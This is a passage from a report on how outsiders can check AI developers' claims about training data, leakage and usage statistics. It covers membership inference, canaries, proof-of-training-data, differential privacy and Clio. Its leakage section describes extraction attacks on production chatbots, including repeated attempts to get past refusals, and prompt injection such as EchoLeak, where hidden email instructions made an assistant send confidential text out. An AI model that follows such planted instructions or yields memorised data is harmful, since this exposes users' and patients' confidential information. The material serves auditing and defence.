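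The value of a hit depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the rate were 5%, there would be 45 false hits alongside the 5 correct ones, and a hit would leave the probability unchanged at 10%. An investigator who believed the rate was 1% would mistake that hit for strong evidence.

A test's false positive rate is the probability that it would flag a text if the developer had trained the same model without that text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for commercial models. Measuring it directly would require retraining the model without the text, probably many times. Outsiders don't know what else is in the training set, and retraining would be too expensive even if they did.

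Researchers have used other texts as a substitute, but Zhang and colleagues find problems with each approach. Texts written after the model's training cutoff cannot have been used in training, but they mention newer events and may differ in topic or style. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces these differences, but the test then covers only a short period. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have collected that type of text much earlier.

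Another proposal is to compare how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts, on the theory that the author could equally well have published any of them. Zhang and colleagues object that publication changes what other people write. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because the name appears throughout Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites.

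Mestre's drafts were private, so that objection applies less to them. But other researchers have worked on related enzymes, and a model trained on their papers would predict parts of his drafts well. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag records that were not in the training data but closely resemble records that were. Rezaei and Liu warn that an accused company could discredit an investigator in court by showing how often the test wrongly flags such records.

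Zhang and colleagues seem right about proof, but some positive results can still be useful. Banaei and colleagues could measure error rates because they had the training data and a second model that differed only in the documents they had inserted. A commercial developer might be able to arrange something similar for its own model, at great expense, but its accuser could not. A positive result gives an accuser a reason, perhaps a good one, to ask for the training records, but it cannot establish what they contain.

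Zhang and colleagues accept some other kinds of evidence as sound, including extraction, in which a tester gets the model to output a long, distinctive passage it memorised. They also accept tests in which the data's owner introduces randomness before the developer collects the data.

### Planting canaries

A canary is a unique piece of random text that someone plants in data so that, if it later appears in a model, it shows that the developer used the data. For example, the hospital could write a fictitious patient note containing a made-up reference number. It would list 1,000 possible numbers, draw one at random, put it in the note and keep the other 999 away from the provider.

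When the provider releases a new model, the hospital puts each of the 1,000 numbers into the note in turn and ranks the versions by the model's score. If the provider did not train on the note, the scores do not depend on which number the hospital drew, so the chance that the drawn number ranks first is 1 in 1,000.

This avoids the problem with ordinary membership inference, because the hospital knows the false-positive rate from its own random draw. The hospital does not need to retrain the model or know what else is in the training set. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that if the tester counts any of the top *k* places among *N* versions as a hit, the false-positive rate is at most *k*/*N*. The OLMo 2 experiment used coin flips to much the same effect for a collection of real documents.

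The chance that a provider is innocent after a positive test depends on the test's false-positive rate, how often it detects real training use, and the prior probability that the provider trained on the data. Suppose the false-positive rate is 1 in 1,000, the test detects half of all cases, and the prior is 10%. A positive result would then raise the probability of training use to about 98%, so the chance of innocence would be about 2%, not 0.1%. A negative result would lower the probability of training use to about 5%.

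The hospital has to plant the canary before the provider collects the data. Mestre can no longer add one to the chats he had before the announcement. The hospital should also be able to show that it chose the number beforehand, for instance by leaving the list and the result of the draw with a notary. Otherwise the provider could object that the hospital ran the test first and then picked the number that scored best.

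The number must not influence anything else the provider might train on. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in the code of a web page, where only software that collects web pages is likely to read it. In a hospital, an employee might copy the fictitious note into another system, and it could reach the provider from there. A positive result would show that the provider had trained on the note, but not how the provider got it. The hospital could plant a different canary in each system to trace the route, but it would have to account for the higher chance of a false alarm. With 20 canaries, the probability that at least one comes first by luck is about 2%.

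One copy of the canary is unlikely to be enough. Banaei and colleagues could detect most of their papers only after somewhere between four and eight exposures, and a short reference number may need more. Developers also remove duplicate documents from their training data, so the hospital could put the same number in several differently worded notes. A filter that strips out identifying numbers might still delete the canary. If the test does not detect the canary, the provider may have filtered it out and still trained on the rest of the notes.

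The hospital also needs the model's score for every version of the note. A chatbot returns only text, and the interfaces that companies offer to programmers may provide few or none of the probabilities needed to compute a score. If the provider computes the scores itself, the hospital must again trust the provider, unless someone independent watches the calculation. A customer who wants to use canaries should therefore make sure the contract guarantees access to scores.

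Watermarking works on a similar principle but spreads the signal through ordinary prose. The owner's software uses words from a secret, randomly chosen part of the vocabulary more often than usual, and a model trained on enough of the resulting text will use those words more often too. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect this when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. One hospital could never supply that much of a general-purpose model's training data, but it might if the provider were adapting a small model for a few customers.

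### Proving that data was not used

None of these tests would help Anthropic prove its denial, because the denial covers every transcript and every stage of training, and a tester can only look for particular texts. Similarly, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that it is very hard to verify that a developer has reported all of its training data without knowing what might be missing.

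A developer can offer its own records as evidence. But according to *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023), developers tend to make general claims that nobody can verify, especially about the later stages of training. Chats with users are most obviously useful in those stages.

The least demanding option is for the developer to answer questions about individual documents, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. Mestre would submit a passage from his dissertation, and Anthropic would say whether it was in the training data. Like the hospital's search of a provider's storage, this would let strangers test guesses about other people's data. Mestre would also still have to take Anthropic's word for the answer.

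Searching a large training set is technically feasible. Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2's training data for passages of 40 words or more that matched their documents, and replaced 156 candidates that overlapped. They caution that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. For commercial models, the main obstacle is getting access to the training data, but paraphrase would also be a serious problem in Mestre's case. If a developer used one model to summarise his chats and trained another on the summaries, a search for his exact words would find nothing.

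#### Data-lineage records

Data-lineage records could help with paraphrased data because they trace where each piece of training data came from and how the developer processed it. They should show that a set of summaries came from users' chats even if no sentence survived unchanged. It would be useful to Mestre if the records showed that no file in the training set came from conversation logs, directly or through another dataset. He has called for AI companies to clearly separate the data a model handles while answering users from its training data. That separation would make such records easier to keep and check.

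Keeping these records is practical at current scale because it mostly involves labelling files and automatically recording each processing step. The records would reveal the developer's suppliers, data mixture and filtering methods, so the developer would probably show them only to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would then have to check them against storage systems and training logs, because a careless engineer can copy chats into a folder without recording their source, and a dishonest developer can label them as something else.

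#### Commitments to the training set

To stop a developer from rewriting its records after a dispute begins, an auditor can ask the developer to commit to the training set beforehand. The developer runs the data through a hash function to produce a short fingerprint, then publishes it or deposits it with a third party. If the developer later changes even one character of the data, the fingerprint will no longer match. The developer can also arrange the fingerprints of individual documents in a tree, which lets it prove that a particular document is in the committed set without revealing the others. If it sorts the fingerprints, it can prove that an exact document is absent by showing two adjacent entries between which that document's fingerprint would have to appear.

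Computing fingerprints takes little computation compared with training a model, so this works even for very large training sets. A well-designed commitment also reveals almost nothing until the developer opens part of it. But the proof of absence covers only exact copies, because adding a single comma to a document changes its fingerprint completely. More importantly, the commitment shows only that the list has not changed, so a developer could commit to a clean list and train on something else.

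#### Proof-of-training-data

Proof-of-training-data is meant to connect the list to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines it as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. Related work had proposed that developers document the training process itself. In the version described in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals during training, and records which data it used between them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, trains on the listed data, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the next checkpoint.

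Choi and colleagues describe ways to make such a record harder to fake. The developer can commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which the training software generates its random choices, so that it cannot try many seeds and pick one that suits a false record. A model also tends to overfit temporarily to data it has just processed, so a verifier can look for traces of a document in a checkpoint saved soon after the developer claims to have used it. This is probably better than testing the finished model, since in the OLMo 2 experiment the trace of a document fell to 39% of its peak after 4,000 to 6,000 further updates to the weights, and to 19% after 12,000 to 16,000.

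In experiments, their procedures caught many kinds of cheating, including every known attack from the earlier research. This is good evidence that they would catch a developer that invents its training record or hides a large dataset, but weaker evidence that they would catch one that leaves out a single dissertation. Repeating a training step on different hardware can produce slightly different weights, so the verifier has to tolerate small discrepancies, and a few missing documents might change the weights by less than the verifier tolerates.

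The proof would also reveal most of what the developer wants to protect. A verifier who repeats part of the training needs the checkpoints and the data, which might include other users' chats. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* also points out that checking every interval means repeating the whole training run. The verifier could check a random sample of intervals, but might miss the interval in which the developer used the chats.

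Repeating a training run is possible for a small, open model. Banaei and colleagues at a university repeated one training stage of a model with a billion weights, using the Allen Institute's published data and code. Commercial models are much larger, and their later training is harder to reproduce because the model generates some of its training text during the run. For these models, proof-of-training-data is still a research proposal, whereas developers could introduce lineage records and commitments now. Any proof of training data would also apply to only one set of weights. Mestre was concerned about future versions of Claude, so Anthropic would need to provide new evidence with each release.

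## Testing whether a system leaks the confidential data it holds

A provider that holds a hospital's patient notes may claim that nobody else can extract them. Data can leak from an AI system in three main ways. A model may have memorised text from its training data and repeat it to a stranger. The software around the model may show one user's chats to another, or bring up a stored detail in the wrong conversation. An assistant that can open private files may also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email or web page, and send the files out. Each needs its own test, because a system that is secure against one kind of leak may still be vulnerable to another.

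### Memorised training text

A model has memorised a text if its weights encode that particular text, and extraction means getting the model to output it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) stresses that a model can memorise text that nobody manages to extract. Researchers usually count an output as extraction only if it matches at least 50 tokens of the text, or about 37 words, because a model can produce shorter phrases by coincidence.

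Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues gave an early demonstration of such a leak in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020). They had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, generate a large amount of text, then picked out 1,800 passages to which it gave suspiciously high probabilities. With OpenAI's help, they confirmed that over 600 were word-for-word copies of training data. One contained a person's name, address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the copied passages appeared in only one training document.

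Three years later ChatGPT looked much safer, because OpenAI had trained it to converse rather than just continue a text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found a type of prompt that made it stop responding conversationally. For $200 they extracted over 10,000 different training passages, which they identified by searching for them in nine terabytes of public web text. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, and 16.9% contained memorised personal information.

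They also gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages that they knew it had memorised, and it completed only 3.5% of them exactly. A related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation completed 75%. An outsider who ran only this ordinary test on the chatbot would have wrongly concluded that it had memorised almost nothing.

More recent chatbots have also reproduced long texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue word for word, and kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for the first Harry Potter book:

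| Model | Share of the book extracted | Attempts to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

Most of the experiments on other books recovered 10% or less. The companies have since released newer models, so the percentages may not apply to current products. Famous books are also easy to extract because the web contains many copies of them, whereas a patient note might appear in the training data once.

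#### Extracting conversations

Training on users' chats is closer to the hospital's concern. Of the six developers King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing identifying details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training on them. Models can also repeat text from the later stages of training, where such chats are most useful. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that when researchers prompted open models with markers that developers introduce in late training, many of the outputs were identical or very close to training examples. The researchers could confirm this only because the developers had published the training data.

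Models that a company adapts to a narrow set of conversations may be more likely to leak them. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) examines bots that carry out tasks for users and keep a structured record of what each user wants. When the researchers knew nothing about the conversations, up to 67% of the individual details they extracted, such as phone numbers, were correct, as were up to 26% of complete records. When they already knew part of a record, the best results rose to 100% and just over 70%. A hospital therefore has more reason to worry about a bot that the provider has trained on the hospital's notes and offers to other clinics than about a general-purpose model trained on the notes once.

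#### Mistaking a good guess for a leak

Researchers can easily overstate extraction, as a dispute in 2026 showed. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that models could reproduce 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. Cooper objected that this figure counted matches as short as five words, pooled from about 100 times as much generated text as the book contained. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the passages, which could give away their wording. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words, were real extraction, but the 85–90% figure does not measure that.

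A tester can find out how many matches are coincidences by running the same test on text the model has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 newer ones. The model correctly produced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good prediction. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%.

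The same team found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but that even 100,000 attempts at each passage would extract only 12.3% of the book word for word. The rest of the memorised text is in the weights, but is too improbable for anyone to obtain by ordinary prompting. Failing to extract a text is therefore no evidence that the model has not memorised it. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) adds that results can change significantly with the extraction method, the model or the text, so a single test cannot support broad claims about a model.

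The hospital can run its own extraction test with canaries, which are fictitious patient notes that it sends to the provider in the normal way. When a new model comes out, the hospital enters the first half of each note and checks whether the model supplies the rest. It should do the same with fictitious notes that it never sent, to see how much the model can guess. The test needs a fresh account with memory, file access and web search switched off, or the model might retrieve the note from storage. Real notes are a poor choice because every attempt sends confidential text to the provider again.

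### Leaks between users and from stored memory

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI fixed a flaw in ChatGPT's website that could expose a user's private chats. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) reports that researchers at Parameter Labs found that an attacker could publish a crafted chat and send someone the link. If the recipient opened it while logged in, hidden code could copy all their private messages to an outside server. OpenAI rated the flaw critical and paid the researchers $5,000. The fault was in the website, not the model, so no extraction test would have found it. In September, Ofonagoro's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim’s Session* (2026) had reported another flaw, which gave attackers control of a user's session.

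Parameter Labs tested the flaw only on its own accounts, and the hospital can do the same. It opens two accounts, puts a different canary in each, and tries to reach one account's canary from the other through questions, searches and shared links. It should get the provider's permission before doing anything beyond normal use, such as altering the requests the browser sends.

A system that passes a leak test may still leak later, because some flaws appear only briefly. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats, but not the contents, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Bug Let People See Other Users’ Chat History Titles*. IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023) reports that OpenAI may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. A test the week before would probably have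 found nothing. Other flaws last longer. In December 2024 an outside researcher told Meta that users of its chatbot could read other people's prompts and answers, and Meta fixed the flaw a month later. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta AI was leaking chatbot prompts and answers to unauthorized users*, it is unclear how long the flaw had existed.

Stored memory can cause a leak within a single account. ChatGPT saves facts about its users and draws on them in later chats. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports that it does this with health details even when the user has not asked it to remember them. Of the memories analysed in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information about the user. If several nurses share an account, a diagnosis from one patient's notes could turn up in a letter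 about another patient.

Any customer can test whether a system carries confidential details from one chat into another. For example, a hospital can mention a made-up patient's unusual allergy in one chat, then open a new chat, ask for a letter about someone else, and check whether the allergy appears. It should repeat the test after deleting the original chat, and again after deleting the saved memory, to find out which deletion removes the detail.

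### Assistants with access to private files

Companies increasingly connect assistants to their email, calendars and shared folders. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the assistant will read. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* cites research showing that a crafted email or web page could make a vulnerable assistant leak sensitive information.

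The best-known case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could exploit it by sending an email with hidden instructions to someone at the target company. When that employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions to put confidential text into a web request to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim Labs published it and said that no customers had been affected.

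To test its own assistant, the hospital can set up an account containing only fictitious files, with a canary in each. It then sends emails and documents containing hidden instructions to the account, and asks the assistant to do ordinary work, such as summarising the morning's messages. The tester has to check whether the canary reaches the destination named in the instructions, such as a server the hospital controls, because the assistant's replies can look normal even when the data leaves by another path.

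This kind of leak requires access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and some way of sending data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, whatever the model does. An assistant that reads patient notes but cannot open web addresses or send messages is therefore much easier to defend than one trained to ignore suspicious instructions. The hospital should repeat the test whenever it connects a new tool.

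### What 3,000 clean attempts show

Suppose the hospital runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no leaks. If the true leak rate is *p* per conversation, the probability of this result is:

(1 − *p*)^3,000

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below that. The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean attempts.

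A limit of 0.1% on the leak rate still allows up to 10,000 leaks in 10 million similar conversations. To bring the limit down to one leak in 10 million, the hospital would need about 30 million clean attempts. The test conversations must also resemble real use. Running 3,000 different prompts is much more informative than running 30 prompts 100 times each, because the repeated runs test only those 30 prompts.

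The limit does not hold against attackers, because they do not pick their prompts at random. If one prompt in 10 million always causes a leak, 3,000 random prompts will miss it 99.97% of the time, but an attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly. In the ChatGPT experiment, Nasr and colleagues' special prompt produced training data about 150 times as often as normal use did. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of causing at least one.

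Skilled testers who try to break the system provide better evidence about deliberate attacks than a large random sample does. If they fail, they cannot express that result as a percentage, but they can report what they tried, how long they spent and what access they had. The reader then has to judge whether a real attacker would do better.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy can limit leakage from training data even against attackers whose methods nobody has thought of yet. Developers also use it to publish usage statistics, but for training it works by comparing two possible datasets, *D* and *D′*, that differ in one unit of data, such as one patient's notes. *M* is the training procedure, which involves randomness, and *S* is any set of models that it might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every *S*:

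Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

Adding or removing one patient's notes can make any outcome at most e^ε times as likely, apart from a small allowance, δ. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. To provide this guarantee, the developer caps how much each patient's notes can change the weights in a training step, then adds enough random noise to obscure the remaining effect.

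Epsilon is easier to interpret as a change in odds. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular patient's notes were in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 9. If δ is negligible, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most the following:

| ε | Largest change in the odds | A 10% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 2.7 times | 23% |
| 2 | About 7.4 times | 45% |
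| 8 | About 3,000 times | 99.7% |

At an epsilon of 8, the guarantee allows an attacker to become almost certain that the notes were used, but it can still protect against extraction. If a note contains a random ten-digit number, an attacker with one guess starts with a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting it right. The guarantee allows that chance to grow by a factor of about 3,000, which still leaves it at about 1 in 3 million. *Provably Confidential Language Modelling* (2022) reports that in earlier experiments, training with an epsilon of 8 or even 16 stopped extraction in practice, and these low odds help explain why.

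#### What one unit means

A claimed epsilon means little until the developer states which unit it protects. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a billion-weight model trained from scratch with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an epsilon of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words.

The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, but one document or person can appear in several. Google's software could split a long document across sequences, and it could include the same document up to seven times. Under the standard rule for groups, seven sequences together have an epsilon of up to 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of 1.2 million. A patient whose details appear in 20 notes would have even less protection. The true leakage may be far lower than these limits, but a hospital that wants to protect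 patients should ask for a guarantee whose unit is the patient.

Google also tried to extract about a million training samples from VaultGemma by giving it 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every earlier Gemma model it compared. The protection made the model much less capable. VaultGemma scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, against 39.8 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same size. Google considers it comparable in overall usefulness to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

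A less demanding option is to apply differential privacy only to the later stages of training. Google warns that this leaves the original training data unprotected, and that calling such a model "private" can give a false sense of security. It might be enough for the hospital if its notes are used only in those later stages.

### Auditing a claimed epsilon

The proof behind a claimed epsilon applies only if the software implements the mathematics exactly. A programming error in the cap or the noise could invalidate the claim without visibly changing the model. Auditors can check for such errors with canaries. They flip a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, let the developer train the model, and then use membership inference to guess which ones were included.

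Differential privacy limits how well they can guess. Leaving out δ, the true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, so the auditors can calculate:

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate)

If epsilon is 2, a test with a 1% false-positive rate should detect at most about 7.4% of the canaries. If the auditors detect 20% at that false-positive rate, epsilon must be at least ln(20), or about 3, so the developer's claim is false. A real audit must also allow for sampling error in both rates.

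If the auditors detect only 5%, epsilon is at least 1.6. This is consistent with the claim, but also with an epsilon of 10, because a better test or more conspicuous canaries might have detected more. The audit therefore gives only a lower bound on leakage, and that bound can be low. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, their basic test detected 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false-positive rate of 1%, which implies an epsilon of at least 1.3. The model would have passed this audit for a claimed epsilon of 2, even though they had used no differential privacy.

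Choosing good canaries is especially hard for language models. For *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024), researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 on a set of conversations and used as canaries tokens that never occurred in them. They say it is still unclear how to design the best canaries. An upper limit on leakage has to come from the proof and an inspection of the training code and its settings. Outsiders need the developer's cooperation for both the inspection and the canary test, since both require access to the training run.

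### From "no leak found" to "safe with confidential data"

Any of these tests can support the statement "no leak found", as long as the provider also reports which version it tested, which methods it used and how many attempts it made. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the testing was thorough or just a few hours of casual prompting.

A claim that leakage is bounded needs support from either a random sample or a proof. A large random sample of conversations with no leaks puts an upper bound on the leak rate in similar conversations with the same version of the system, but not on the rate under attack. Differential privacy provably limits what any attacker can learn from the model about one unit of training data. It doesn't protect a note that a nurse pastes into a chat, the assistant's saved memory, or the files it can open.

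A claim that an AI system is safe with confidential data covers everything that handles the data, and much of that is ordinary software. In October 2026 the security site Cybernews found that 302.ai, an AI platform, had left a store of 17.6 million files open. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that the store held over 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, and *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it also held business documents. Nobody has confirmed that criminals found the files before Cybernews did. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had earlier left a database with over a million log entries open in the same way. In July 2026, *A trove of users’ seemingly private conversations with Anthropic’s Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) reported that such conversations had appeared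 in Google's search results.

According to *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, data brokers have reportedly sold chatbot transcripts collected by browser extensions, including patient information that healthcare workers had typed in. The models behind those chatbots could have passed every extraction test. To support the broader claim that its system doesn't leak confidential data, a provider also needs evidence about its storage, website, staff access and suppliers, and a hospital that uses the system has to check its own computers.

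## Checking statements about use and misuse without reading conversations

Developers that report how people use or misuse a model usually have a second model count the cases, because users send too many messages for staff to read and most users expect privacy. The public sees only the resulting percentages. To judge them, readers need to know which conversations the developer counted, how the second model sorted them, and what the developer left out before publishing.

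### How Clio works

Anthropic does much of its counting with Clio, a system it now calls Anthropic Insights. These are the main steps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe them in *Clio* (2024):

1. Claude reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. A nurse's long chat about a difficult discharge letter might become "the user asked for help with a letter about a patient".
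2. A program converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups with similar numbers.
3. Claude reads 50 answers from each group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description of what sets the group apart.
4. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. Claude rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that could identify a person or a small organisation.

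The result is a list of activities and the share of conversations devoted to each. In a sample of one million conversations from October 2024, for example, web and mobile app development accounted for over 10%. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so Anthropic can afford to repeat the analysis often.

To test the sorting, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful subjects such as making illegal drugs, it sorted 84% correctly. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of Claude's summaries accurate. They then checked 5,904 conversations and found that about 3% did not clearly belong in the group Clio had assigned.

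Clio's privacy results were also good. The program that rates privacy, which was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final descriptions. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They doubt that Anthropic's later outside audit ruled out such attacks.

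The 94% figure may overstate accuracy on real chats, because Claude both wrote and sorted the artificial ones, and real users may write less clearly than Claude does. The 2024 study also tested only sorting by topic, so Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite the study's accuracy figures when Claude has judged a model's behaviour or a user's emotions.

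### OpenAI's study and the reports of 2026

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known study, sorts messages into categories that the researchers chose beforehand. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 onwards and took one message from each. A program removed personal details, and a language model then labeled the message, using up to ten earlier messages as context. It assigned one of 24 topics and separately classified the message as work-related or not. Nobody on the team read any messages. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to work.

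Fixed categories make it easy to compare one month with the next, but they cannot reveal a use that nobody thought to list. Clio can find such uses, but according to Anthropic's appendix, two runs on the same conversations will produce different groups. A change in a group's size may therefore not reflect a change in use.

The 2026 reports are more frequent and more detailed. OpenAI publishes ChatGPT figures on a site called Signals, including some for September 2026. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) samples conversations at a higher rate than earlier editions and gives separate results for chats and the API. Both companies still choose the sample and run the classifiers themselves.

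Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave outsiders more influence. The three groups wrote their own questions and could publish whatever they found. Anthropic ran the questions on its servers, reviewed every description of a group of conversations, and had the final say on what to share. It redacted or removed descriptions covering between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study, mainly to avoid revealing how users had got around its safeguards. It told the researchers why in each case, and it published the same data they had received. Outsiders can therefore use that data to check the researchers' conclusions, but they can't check whether it accurately describes the conversations.

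### The sample, the classifier and the categories

Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of training, said they were under 18, or were not logged in, as well as deleted conversations and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of ordinary use, but they would make an estimate of misuse unreliable. If 80 of every 100 harmful conversations came from accounts that OpenAI later banned, a rate calculated from this sample would be about a fifth of the true rate.

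The published results in *Clio* similarly exclude business customers and the API, which someone automating misuse on a large scale might well choose. Anthropic also runs Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, but it lets only a few staff see those results.

Even honestly reported figures can mislead when readers compare different samples. Chatterji and colleagues contrast the 4.2% of ChatGPT messages that concern programming with 33% of work-related conversations on Claude, but the first figure is a share of all messages. About a third of the messages in their sample were for work, so programming would make up at most 13% of work messages, even if every programming message was for work. Claude's share is still much higher, but the gap is far smaller than the one between 4.2% and 33%.

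Researchers check a classifier by comparing its answers with those of people who have read the same conversations. OpenAI's researchers could not read users' messages, so they tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats whose users agreed to their release. According to Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, the test used only 149 conversations, and the human readers often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.46 on the topic and 0.13 on whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer. The human answers on satisfaction therefore gave little basis for judging the classifier. OpenAI published most of its classifiers' instructions but withheld those for satisfaction, so outsiders cannot rerun that classifier even on public chats.

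Good performance on WildChat may not carry over to a company's own data. In its pilot, Anthropic had the outside researchers first try their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat has more casual and creative chats.

The choice of categories also affects how much harm a report finds. A co-author of OpenAI's study, writing in the newsletter forklightning, calls classifying messages "an art rather than a science". Anthropic explains in its appendix that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however trivial. Claude may also label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice", partly because Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions that clearly state harmful behaviour. Anthropic therefore advises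 against using Clio's groups to measure how common a harm is. These errors make a developer look worse, so they don't suggest dishonesty, but they make the figures just as unreliable.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose that 0.01% of conversations are harmful, and that a classifier catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In a million conversations, it would produce these results:

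| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,090 flags, about 8%, are correct. A developer that reported its flags as misuse would overstate the amount of misuse almost elevenfold. If nobody misused the system, the classifier would still flag about 1,000 conversations.

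In principle, the developer can correct for these errors:

true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.109% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.01%, which is right. But for the correction to work, the developer must know the false-alarm rate extremely precisely. If it believed the rate was 0.09%, it would calculate that 0.021% of conversations were harmful, about twice the true figure. If it believed the rate was 0.11%, the answer would be below zero. To measure the false-alarm rate to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to read roughly 400,000 harmless conversations.

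Reading a random sample of the flagged conversations takes much less work. In a sample of 500, reviewers would expect to find about 41 harmful conversations, which would put the share of correct flags between about 6% and 11%. Without such a sample, nobody can tell whether most flags are correct. A second AI model could review the flags, but somebody would then have to check its judgements against human ones.

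Reviewers can't learn anything from the flags about the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. In this example, there are 10 among the nearly 999,000 unflagged conversations, so reviewers who read 10,000 of those would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10. The detection rate has to be measured in a separate test on conversations known to be harmful, and real misuse may not resemble the test.

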